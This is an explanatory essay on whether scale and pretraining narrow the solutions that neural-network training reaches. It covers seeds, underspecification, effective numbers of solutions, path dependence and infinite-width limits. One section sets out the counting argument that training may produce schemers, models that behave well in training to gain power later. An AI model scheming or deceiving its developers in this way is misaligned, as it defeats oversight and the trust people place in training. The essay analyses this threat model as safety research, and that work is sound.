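# Whether scale and pretraining shrink the set of solutions training can reach

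## Seeds, pretraining and the question of how much training leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them through a long series of small corrections, so training the same network twice on the same data gives two networks with different weights. The two may still behave identically, or they may agree on every example anyone checked and differ on one that nobody thought to check.

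Researchers have seen both outcomes in small networks. It is much less clear whether the second becomes rarer in the large models companies now train. The answer matters to the debate about AI risk because one prominent argument that advanced AI will be deceptive starts from the number of different networks that would do equally well in training.

### How a training run works

Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* describes deep learning as searching for a program that does a task well, instead of writing one by hand. A network being trained to label photographs, for example, starts with random connection strengths, called weights, and its labels are wildly wrong. The training software feeds in a photograph, compares the network's answer with the correct one and computes the loss, a number that is larger for worse answers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then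 works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After millions of such steps the network labels similar photographs well, but nobody has chosen the method it uses, and usually nobody knows what that method is.

The random choices in a training run come from a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The seed mainly fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, though researchers can also vary these two separately. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained each version of a small network with five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data order, giving fifteen runs per version that differed in nothing else. Any difference among the fifteen is due to chance,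 not to the data or the designers' decisions.

Developers train current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The right answer is the text that comes next, so no one has to label anything. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights for a shorter time, on narrower material such as examples of good replies to requests.

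Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole answer or carries out a task and receives a score, and SGD then shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's judgements of the answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from a program that checks a calculation or runs the model's code.

Training a frontier model involves at least two seeds. The pretraining seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the text. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so its seed determines less. It sets the order of the new examples and, in reinforcement learning, which of its possible answers the model tries. Two models with different fine-tuning seeds can come from the same pretraining run.

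### Colour or shape

In Cotra's example, a network learns to recognise "thneebs" from pictures in which every thneeb is red and has the same peculiar shape. A network that detects the colour and a network that detects the shape would both make no mistakes in training, but they would disagree about a red object of some other shape, or an object of the right shape in some other colour. Training of this kind is underdetermined, meaning that its data and objective leave open which of several different solutions, or trained networks, results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the word "underspecified" for much the same condition and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

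A network with two weights can illustrate this. Let the weight *c* multiply a signal for "red" and the weight *s* multiply a signal for "right shape", and let the output be the sum, which should be 1 for a thneeb. In every training picture both signals equal 1, so the loss is (*c* + *s* − 1)², which is zero for any pair of weights that adds up to 1. SGD changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because both contribute equally to the error. A run that starts at *c* = 0.4 and *s* = 0 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while a run that starts at 0 and 0.4 ends at 0.3 and 0.7. Both networks output 1 on every training picture, but given a red object of the wrong shape, the first outputs 0.7 and the second 0.3.

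If the signal for red instead has strength 2, infinitely many pairs of weights still give zero loss (all those for which 2*c* + *s* = 1), but each step of SGD now moves *c* twice as far as *s*. When both weights start between −0.1 and 0.1, colour supplies at least 0.68 of the final output of 1. The seed therefore no longer affects whether the model relies mainly on colour or shape, even though the data still allow either.

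The compatible set contains all the solutions a network could represent that do equally well in training. The reachable set contains those that training produces with non-negligible probability when the seed varies. In the last example, the compatible set is an endless line, and the reachable set is a short stretch of it where every solution relies mostly on colour.

Real image networks look more like this second version. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two standard image networks on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested how well a simple classifier could read each feature from the networks' internal activity. In one network, the classifier could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to read than before training. Colour was also easier to read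 than shape in the other network. Colour had already been the easier feature to read before training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that two rules can do equally well in training and gradient descent can still find the same one every time.

Training does not produce the same preference every time, though, at least when we look more closely at what counts as "colour" for a network. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed. They then offered each agent a red line and a yellow gem. Most went for the gem, so they again seemed to prefer colour to shape. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went for the line while others still went for the yellow gem, and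 most navigated as competently as before.

The likely explanation is that computers store yellow as red plus green with no blue. Some agents learned to find the line mainly through the image's red channel and others through the green, and training favoured neither channel. In another batch of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line and differing only in their seeds, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

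### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

All these differences stay hidden until the inputs change. Inputs like those in training are in-distribution, while inputs that differ from them systematically, such as a green line after training on yellow ones, are out-of-distribution. Developers normally test a finished network on examples they held back from training. Those examples are in-distribution, so the test cannot distinguish a colour detector from a shape detector if the two features always occur together.

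Li and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, or did neither, so a network could classify every string correctly by comparing the numbers or by checking the nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as one that opens with a closing parenthesis, the networks fell into distinct groups, most of them following one rule or the other fairly systematically. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed.

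This also happens outside toy tasks. D'Amour and colleagues retrained practical systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predicting clinical outcomes from health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the seed. They then ran tests that departed from the training data in ways that matter in practice. In every application they tried, they found networks that scored equally on ordinary held-out data but differently on these tests. Harder inputs alone could explain a uniform drop in scores, but not differences between networks that should have been interchangeable. The systems were production-grade for 2020 but far from the frontier models of 2026.

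### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a "clock" of 59 numbers and reported two algorithms, both of which reach perfect accuracy. Each algorithm places the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza averages their points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Which one a network learned depended mainly on its design, specifically its width and how much it used attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine its inputs. The starting weights also had some effect.

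McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, have since argued that the Clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further. They found the pizza's disc inside a published Clock network, and concluded from hundreds of trained networks that the Clock as first described does not arise naturally in practice. In November 2026 Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule itself. Every rule that got beyond memorising the examples arrived at the same periodic computation, but the effective number of neurons carrying it in one layer of 256 ranged from about 154 to 254. That number changed a good deal with the learning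 rule and little with the seed. So the best-known case of networks solving one task by different algorithms may be a case of one algorithm in several forms, depending on how finely one describes it.

How much of this carries over to frontier models is uncertain. The small networks learn a single artificial task from random weights. A frontier model is many orders of magnitude larger, trains on a vast range of material, and starts its final stages of training from pretrained weights. The direct test would be to train such a model hundreds of times with different seeds and compare the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this with their maze agents, but they call it infeasible for frontier models.

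### The counting argument

The doubt matters for an argument about deceptive AI. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Some candidates truly want to help, some want to please the child in the short term, and some, the schemers, behave well to get control of the company. Here, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to goals its developers did not intend. Carlsmith (2023) gives the fullest treatment of the idea in *Scheming AIs*, and defines a schemer more narrowly as a model that behaves well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

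Why expect training to produce such a thing? Carlsmith thinks that a fairly large part of the case comes down to some version of a counting argument. In plain form it has three premises:

1. Among the models that would do well in training, schemers far outnumber non-schemers. A very wide variety of goals would give a model reason to perform well now for the sake of something later, whereas the goals that lead to good performance without any such plan are much more specific.
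2. Good performance in training does not separate the two groups, because a schemer performs well on purpose.
3. Training can produce solutions from all over this set, roughly in proportion to their numbers, and not just from some small or special part of it.

Therefore training will probably produce a schemer.

The argument assumes that the model has goals and understands that it is in training, since a model without these features could not scheme. It has stricter and looser forms. Carlsmith relies on a looser one and estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model that has goals and this understanding and was trained by pretraining and RLHF. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the inference outright.

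The third premise concerns the reachable set, the variety of solutions that training can produce. The first two premises cover only what the compatible set contains and why good behaviour in training does not reduce the number of schemers in it. Without the third premise, the count in the first has no bearing on what a developer will get.

The first remaining question is whether scale (the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it) and pretraining reduce the variety of solutions that training reaches. A larger network can represent more solutions, which might suggest more variety, but fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model might suggest less. The second question is whether a reduction in variety would weaken the case for expecting a schemer, or whether that depends on which solutions are left.

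## What it means for two runs to reach the same solution

Training with randomly chosen seeds and everything else fixed gives a probability distribution over trained networks. The reachable set is the part of that distribution where the probability is not negligible. The compatible set is defined without probabilities, and it can include solutions that no seed leads to.

The set of solutions that training reaches can be far smaller than the set compatible with the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopping each run once it labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its labels for 100 other images and treated that string of labels as the solution. A network of this size could fit the training images and still produce any string on the other 100, so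 the compatible set has 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰. In a million runs from different random starting weights, a few tens of strings made up 90% of the results. A string picked uniformly at random from the compatible set would get about half the 100 images wrong, whereas the trained networks got fewer than two wrong on average.

Gradient descent is not the main cause of this concentration. Mingard and colleagues also estimated the results of drawing weights at random, without training, and keeping only the draws that fit the training images. Largely the same strings were the most frequent. Some strings correspond to a vastly larger share of the possible weights than others, so counting strings describes the compatible set very differently from counting weight settings.

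The distribution also depends on where training starts, which pretraining changes. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes a network first fitted to the training points mixed with extra, randomly labelled points. When training continued on the real points alone, the network fit them but did no better on new data. Such poor solutions are always in the compatible set, and an unusual start can make them reachable.

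### The effective number of solutions

Weighting each solution by its probability measures variety better than counting the members of the reachable set, which requires an arbitrary cut-off for "non-negligible". If solution *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that two independent runs both reach it is *pᵢ*². The sum over all solutions is the chance that two runs reach the same solution, and the effective number of solutions is one divided by that sum, 1/Σ*pᵢ*². Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

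If ten solutions are equally likely, each contributes 0.01 to the sum, so the total is 0.1 and the effective number is 10. Suppose instead that there are a thousand solutions, and one has probability 0.95 while the rest share the remaining 0.05 equally. The common one contributes 0.9025 and the other 999 together add about 0.0000025, so the effective number is about 1.1. Similarly, a larger network can have a larger compatible set than a small one and still give more uniform results.

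In the digit experiment, if thirty strings account for 90% of the probability, the effective number is at most about 37, however many strings share the remaining 10%.

Researchers estimate the sum from the fraction of pairs of runs that agree, which takes many runs. A solution with probability 0.2 fails to appear in five runs about a third of the time. Rare outcomes also barely change the effective number. If we count the one maze agent in 512 that preferred the white gem as one solution and all the others as another, the effective number is 1.004. Anyone worried about that agent also needs to know its probability. Language models may have a similar problem. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites repeated pretraining runs that behaved much alike apart from a few identifiable outliers.

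We can't interpret any of these numbers until we say when two networks count as the same. Grouping similar solutions can only lower the effective number of solutions, so a coarse description makes training look more uniform than a fine one.

### Weights

By the strictest standard, two runs reach the same solution only if their networks have the same weights, and practically no two runs do. Most of the difference may be trivial, though. A hidden unit, which is between the network's input and its output, receives signals through its incoming weights and passes its result on through its outgoing weights. If two units in a layer swap places along with all their weights, the next layer receives the same total as before. The list of weights changes, but the network's output stays the same for every input.

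The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, about 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶, and the network computes the same function in every order. For a network with several layers, the number of equivalent orderings is the product of the factorials of the layer widths (*Hyper-Representations*, 2024). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts this number at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image network, and notes that only the seed determines which ordering a run ends in. Doubling a layer from 512 units to 1,024 multiplies its number of orderings by roughly 10¹⁴⁷³, but the extra orderings add no new behaviour. The number of compatible weight settings therefore always rises steeply with width, and we can't tell from that rise alone whether wider networks behave in more varied ways.

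Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's as closely as possible, which makes comparing the two more useful. Researchers can then measure the remaining distance between the two sets of weights, or check for a loss barrier, which is a rise in loss along the straight line between them.

### Outputs on familiar inputs

Most people who use a model care about what it does, not its weights. Two models can get the same score and still give different answers. If two networks each label 98 of 100 images correctly and have no errors in common, they agree on only 96. A stricter test for language models compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next piece of text, often using KL divergence to measure the difference.

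Networks that differ only in their starting weights usually make similar predictions on in-distribution inputs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) takes it as established that these predictions are highly correlated.

### Unfamiliar inputs and internal activity

A very small task shows how much this agreement leaves open. XOR asks for the output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *x* and *y*, is 1, and for 0 otherwise, so there are only four training cases. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on its total input if that is positive and outputs 0 if it is not. Here are two networks with two such units each:

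- the difference network: ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*)
- the sum network: ReLU(*x* + *y*) − 2 ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

Both are right in all four cases. But if both inputs are 0.5, the difference network outputs 0 and the sum network outputs 1.

The two networks also differ in which inputs they represent as similar, even though they give the same answers. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in its units. In the difference network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate different units, while (1, 1) and (0, 0) both activate none. In the sum network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical activity, while (1, 1) and (0, 0) produce quite different activity.

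Training does produce this kind of split. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent on XOR from random starts and found six distinct two-unit solutions. These fell into two families that computed different functions, and the similarities between the representations of different inputs in one family were almost uncorrelated with those in the other.

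The random seed determines some of a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the XOR network had a third input that was always 0 in training. SGD changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so if nothing else affected the weights attached to that input, they would never change. If the input were later 1, the network's response would depend on those weights' random initial values. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of optimal solutions for two-layer networks without nonlinear units. In these networks, input directions that never occur in training leave part of the weights completely unconstrained.

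Representations can differ even when two networks give the same output for every possible input. If we give the difference network a third unit that computes ReLU(*x* + *y*) and has an outgoing weight of 0, the output never changes, but the internal activity now includes a unit from the sum network. Larger incoming weights can make that unit dominate a comparison of the networks' activity. Braun and colleagues adjusted a network that recognised handwritten digits until its activity on 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set.

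Two networks can also have the same hidden activity but compute different functions. If the outgoing weights of the difference network change from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1, its hidden activity stays the same, but it now computes *x* − *y*. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that different outputs imply different representations in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference. Similar outputs, however, do not imply similar representations. Whether representations count as similar also depends on the measure. In pairs of BERT language models pretrained with different seeds, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* found that one common measure rated matching layers as quite dissimilar, while another identified them as counterparts.

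A network can compute a function using very odd representations, but nobody expects ordinary training to produce them. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of representations compatible with one function grows with width, up to a limit. They also prove that among the networks with the smallest weights, a single pattern of similarities can remain, and that it is the same at every width. This holds for all six of their XOR solutions. The proofs don't establish whether training finds these small-weight networks.

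Whether two runs reach the same solution seems to depend on their starting weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) reports that pairs of networks with small random starting weights ended up with different individual units but represented the similarities between inputs almost identically. Pairs with large starting weights differed in both respects. Equally many representations were compatible with the task in either case, so the starting weights affected which ones training reached.

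### Mechanism

The last level is the algorithm a network uses. Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the level of detail, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare this to ordinary software, where two programs can search a graph in the same order, nearest neighbours first, but store their lists differently. A programmer might call them one algorithm or two.

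One account of modular addition shows how much the number of solutions depends on what counts as the same solution. In this account, a network picks a few frequencies, each a different way of winding the numbers round a circle. For each frequency, groups of neurons narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups support. Addition modulo 59 has 29 possible frequencies. If every run used four of them and all combinations were equally likely, there would be 23,751 solutions when counted by choice of frequencies, but only one when counted by general method.

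### Path dependence

AI safety researchers often discuss these questions using the term "path dependence". *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes what it learns later, and a small early change can alter the final model. If it is low, the order of learning hardly matters, and researchers might predict the outcome from general principles, such as a preference for simple solutions.

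Hebbar and Hubinger break the idea into eight aspects, three of which bear directly on the reachable set:

- **Variance across runs** is how much the final models differ when only the seed changes.
- **Sensitivity to small changes of setup** is how much they differ when, say, two companies follow broadly the same recipe but implement the details differently.
- **Distinct clusters** exist if the models fall into a few separate types instead of spreading along a continuum. For example, each model might answer five related reasoning questions with all yeses or all noes, and never a mixture.

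They group these aspects together because they expect them to be correlated, but they admit they have no proof of this and that each could vary separately.

The two-weight thneeb network shows how that could happen. When red was the stronger signal, every seed led to a network that relied mainly on colour. If another company's camera made shape the stronger signal, all of that company's networks would rely on shape. The solution would vary little across seeds but a lot with the setup. When the two signals were equally strong, the seed did matter, but the networks didn't form clusters, because colour's share of the output could take any value in a range. Computing an effective number in such a case requires first dividing the range into bins. The parentheses networks of Li and colleagues varied across seeds and also fell into fairly distinct groups.

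The reachable set comes from varying only the seed, so it shows only how much runs of the same recipe differ. If a company finds no difference between seeds, it has not shown that a competitor's similar recipe would produce the same model.

A small change during training can greatly alter a network's final weights without greatly altering its behaviour. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, made a tiny change to the copy and trained both on exactly the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough for the two networks to end up separated by a loss barrier. The same change made later had no such effect. A barrier shows that the networks lie in different basins, the connected regions of low loss, but even networks that compute the same function can lie in different basins if their units are ordered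 differently.

Readers of Hebbar and Hubinger's post disagreed about how much path dependence there is. One offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current designs, since results replicate so well. Another thought it would vary between training processes, and that low path dependence was very hard to establish because that requires showing that two models are equivalent on nearly all inputs. Replication mostly concerns scores on standard tests, so both could be right if training is highly consistent on familiar inputs and much less so on others.

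### What would count as shrinking

Whether scale or pretraining shrinks the reachable variety is thus a separate question at each level.

| Level | Sign that variety has shrunk |
|---|---|
| Weights | After researchers match up the units, runs lie closer together or more pairs share a basin |
| Outputs in-distribution | Runs disagree on fewer familiar inputs at the same accuracy |
| Outputs out-of-distribution | Runs show fewer patterns of answers, or a narrower spread, on the same unfamiliar inputs |
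| Representations | Runs agree more closely about which inputs are alike |
| Mechanism | More runs use one algorithm, at a fixed level of detail |

The condition about accuracy is needed because more accurate models almost inevitably agree more on familiar inputs. When two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two networks that each get 10% of inputs wrong can therefore disagree on at most 20% of them, and two that each get 1% wrong can disagree on at most 2%. Larger models usually make fewer errors, so this kind of agreement would rise with scale even if the seed still determined everything that the training data did not.

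## Whether added capacity makes room for different solutions or removes it

A larger network has more weights to fit to the same data, which suggests that it can fit the data in more ways. But it also combines the outputs of more units, and random differences between units tend to cancel when there are many of them. This can shrink the set of solutions that training can reach.

### More weights, more ways to fit

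The thneeb network had two weights and one equation to satisfy, *c* + *s* = 1, which left a line of solutions. With three weights, one equation would leave a plane. In general, each independent constraint removes one dimension, so *P* weights and *m* constraints leave a zero-loss set of *P* − *m* dimensions.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks of any design, if their units are smooth functions and the loss is the squared error. Each target number counts as one constraint, so a training example with ten target numbers counts as ten. The result holds generically, meaning that some datasets break it but an arbitrarily small change to their targets restores it. The set could be empty, though Cooper rules this out for certain networks whose last hidden layer has at least one unit per training example.

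Suppose a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer has to fit 1,000 examples. Each hidden unit has ten incoming weights, one outgoing weight and an adjustable threshold. With 256 hidden units, the network has 3,072 parameters, and fitting the examples leaves 2,072 dimensions free. With 4,096 units, it has 49,152 parameters, and 48,152 dimensions remain free. The same data remove about a third of the dimensions in the narrow network and 2% in the wide one.

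Many of these extra dimensions add no new behaviour. A wider network can replace a unit whose outgoing weight is 1 with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are *a* and 1 − *a*. Every value of *a* gives the same function, so these solutions form a line. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if the smallest perfect network is unique apart from the order of its units, the zero-loss set of a wider network consists of connected flat pieces, all generated from that one small solution. Moving along the thneeb line, by contrast, changes the answer for a red object of the wrong shape, but *P* − *m* counts both kinds of dimension.

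The formula also fits some kinds of training better than others, because Cooper assumed more weights than data points. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes modern systems with hundreds of billions of weights that train on trillions of tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads. For pretraining on that scale, *P* − *m* would be negative. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is much closer to Cooper's setting. Even there, the formula describes only the compatible set, and someone who relied on it alone would expect large networks to overfit far more than they do.

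### Why random starts average out

To see how width affects the set of solutions training can reach, we can give the thneeb network *n* units, each with one weight for red and one for shape, and average over the units to get the network's output. Call the average weights *c* and *s*. SGD moves every weight by the same amount at each step, so the difference *D* = *c* − *s* stays constant during training. Training ends when *c* + *s* = 1, so a red object of the wrong shape gets the output *c* = (1 + *D*)/2. The only source of randomness in this output is the starting value of *D*.

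If the starting weights are independent and each has variance 1, then *D* is the average of *n* independent differences, each with variance 2. Its variance is 2/*n*, so the variance of the output is 1/(2*n*). At width 256, the output has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.044 across seeds. At width 4,096, which is 16 times wider, the mean is the same and the standard deviation is 0.011, or 4 times smaller.

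Real units are nonlinear, and they influence each other during training. Write the output of a two-layer network as

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *g*(*x*, *wᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* stands for all the weights of unit *i*, and *g* is what that unit contributes. Before training the units are independent random draws, so the variance of *f*(*x*) is *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one unit's contribution. Each training step then changes *wᵢ* by

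−*η* × the average over examples of [*f*(*xⱼ*) − *yⱼ*] × ∂*g*(*xⱼ*, *wᵢ*)/∂*wᵢ*,

where *yⱼ* is the correct answer for example *j* and *η* sets the step size. The other units enter this formula only through the errors in square brackets.

Each unit's path depends on its own starting weights and on those errors. With the errors held fixed across seeds, the units stay independent, so the output's variance is one unit's variance divided by *n*. The errors also differ between seeds, but because they are averages over *n* units, they differ by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. That shifts every unit by a similar amount and adds another difference of order 1/√*n* to the output. Over a fixed number of steps, these differences add up to a constant times 1/√*n*, so the variance is still proportional to 1/*n*. As *n* grows without bound, every seed gives the same function, called the infinite-width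 limit.

The argument works for any fixed input *x*, but the constant can be much larger when *x* is unlike the training data, because training doesn't directly correct the network on such inputs.

### The conditions

This result depends on dividing by *n*. If the thneeb network divides the sum of its units by √*n* instead, the starting value of *D* has variance 2 at every width, and the output for a red object of the wrong shape has a standard deviation of 0.71 whether the network has 256 units or 4,096.

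The choice of scaling also affects how a network learns. With √*n*, each weight in a wide network barely has to move for the output to fit the data, so the hidden units still respond to inputs almost as they did at the start. This is called lazy training. With *n*, the weights have to move further, and the hidden units change what they respond to, which is called feature learning.

The derivation also assumes that all runs use the same data in the same order. A batch of unusual examples pushes all the units at once, so its effect doesn't cancel in the average. Two very wide networks trained on their data in different orders can therefore still differ, even if their starting weights no longer matter. The number of training steps also has to stay fixed as the width grows, because small differences between runs can compound if training continues for long enough.

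### Measurements

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained 20 networks of each size to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The variance between runs peaked when the networks were just large enough to fit all 10,000 training images, then fell, so adding capacity can increase variety before reducing it. Beyond the peak, the spread shrank in proportion to the number of weights to the power −1/4. The number of weights in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width *n*, so this matches the predicted 1/√*n*.

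These networks used the √*n* scaling, and their random starting outputs did not shrink with width. Training suppressed the differences between these outputs near the training data. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation survives at infinite width when the data are finite, but they treat it as negligible because their dataset was large. It may not be negligible on inputs far from the data, as the thneeb example shows.

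In a follow-up, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) subtracted each network's starting output and varied the scale of the remainder across 11 orders of magnitude. Changing the scale moved the networks from feature learning to lazy training. In both regimes, the variance between seeds fell in inverse proportion to width, except that it rose sharply at extremely small scales. But the scale determined which limit the networks approached as they widened, and the two regimes' limits had different error rates. Fully connected networks mostly did better with lazy training, while a convolutional network, which is designed for images, did better on photographs when it learned features.

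Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested larger networks, scaled so that they keep learning features as they widen. In most of the experiments the networks saw little or no repeated data. The width at which a network behaved almost like the widest one depended on the task:

| Task | Width needed | Amount of training |
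|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small images) | 128 | One pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet (photographs) | About 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | About 4,000 | One pass |

These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. Beyond matching in average scores, wide networks gave nearly the same score to the right answer on individual test images and agreed on which inputs to represent as similar. Early in training on the small images, networks of different widths also showed the same small ups and downs from one batch to the next. This fits the point about data order, since batch noise that looks the same at every width is not averaging out as networks get wider.

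On ImageNet and in language modelling, the narrower networks drifted away from the wider ones as training went on, and the width needed to stay close to the limit kept growing. Vyas and colleagues traced this to variance between seeds and a systematic shift. The variance fell as one over the width, and they could remove it by averaging the outputs of many networks. The shift remained after averaging, so the average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. In narrow networks, the shift was much larger than the variance. Repeating a small experiment with many seeds therefore shows how much small networks vary, but even the average of those runs may be a poor guide to what a large network would do.

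In 2019, by contrast, Geiger and colleagues found that an average of 20 medium-sized networks reached about 80.7% accuracy on photographs, while single networks of the largest size reached about 77.5%. Their follow-up suggests this is because, under the scaling they used, widening a network also moves it from feature learning towards lazy training.

Vyas and colleagues found that networks agreed less when they trained on the same data many times. With 200,000 images, differences on the training set persisted even at the largest widths, though differences on test images nearly vanished. When half the labels in a smaller set were wrong, the variance between seeds was much larger. All of these studies tested networks on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so they show agreement only on familiar inputs.

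### Longer training and deeper networks

When companies widen their models, they also add layers and train on more data. Vyas and colleagues state that their results assume a fixed training time and do not cover limits where training time and width grow together.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, explain that the usual bounds on the gap between a finite network and its infinite-width limit grow exponentially with training time, so each extra unit of time multiplies the width needed by about 2.7. They prove that the gap grows much more slowly, as a power of time, for some two-layer networks. Their main conditions are that units close to a correct solution get pulled towards it, and that nudging one unit disturbs the others only a little on average. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*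 (2025) extends the infinite-width theory to a network that trains on one task and then another. In that limit, the similarities between inputs that the network represents after both stages don't depend on its random starting weights.

According to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the infinite-width limit with a fixed amount of data describes wide networks well on simple image tasks but overestimates performance when the dataset is much larger than the model. Simon and colleagues note that when data and model size grow together, the limit can depend on the ratio between them. Scaling up both may therefore lead toward a different function than adding width alone would. Much of this work rests on the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists hold this belief,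 but nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

The effect of adding depth depends on the network's design. In a residual network, including a transformer, each layer adds a correction to a list of numbers carried through the network. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that the random parts of these corrections can average out across layers just as they do across units. With *L* layers of *M* units each, the network's distance from the infinitely wide limit after a fixed number of training steps is at most of order 1/*L* + 1/√(*LM*). Even a network with one unit per layer approaches this limit if it is deep enough.

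Chizat's result requires each layer's contribution to shrink in proportion to 1/*L*. If it shrinks as 1/√*L* instead, the running list drifts randomly from layer to layer. Simon and colleagues report that transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions, and they consider it unclear which limit matters more. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) measured the errors from finite width and finite depth in networks without nonlinear units, up to 12,288 wide and equally deep. The width error stayed close to 1/√*n* throughout training, and the depth error fell faster, approaching 1/*L*.

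Depth does not help networks without this running list in the same way. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last* (2026) explains that corrections for finite width stop being negligible once depth grows in proportion to width. In 2020 experiments, Geiger and colleagues found that individual networks with nine hidden layers did worse than those with three, but averages over many networks hardly differed. They took this as a sign that depth had increased the randomness from the starting weights.

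### Capacity and simplicity

Averaging gives a reason for wide networks trained by the same recipe to agree. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observe a convergence between models' representations and propose broader reasons to explain it, which would make large models end up alike even when their designs differ.

The capacity hypothesis in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" assumes that a best possible representation exists for the usual training objectives. Small models may be unable to express it and so settle on different approximations, while large models can express it and will tend to converge on it.

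The argument assumes that this best representation exists, and it also requires the representation to be unique and training to find it. Cooper's theorem makes uniqueness doubtful in terms of weights, because a network with more weights than it needs has a whole surface of equally good best solutions. Some of these are harmless duplicates, but others, such as those along the thneeb line, behave differently on new inputs. Extra capacity helps models reach the best score but also increases the number of ways to reach it, so something else has to determine which solution training finds.

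Huh and colleagues' simplicity bias hypothesis is that when many solutions fit the data, deep networks tend to find simple ones, "and the bigger the model, the stronger the bias." Good evidence supports the first part, including Mingard and colleagues' digit experiment. The growth of the bias with size is what would make larger models more alike, but Huh and colleagues assume it rather than derive it.

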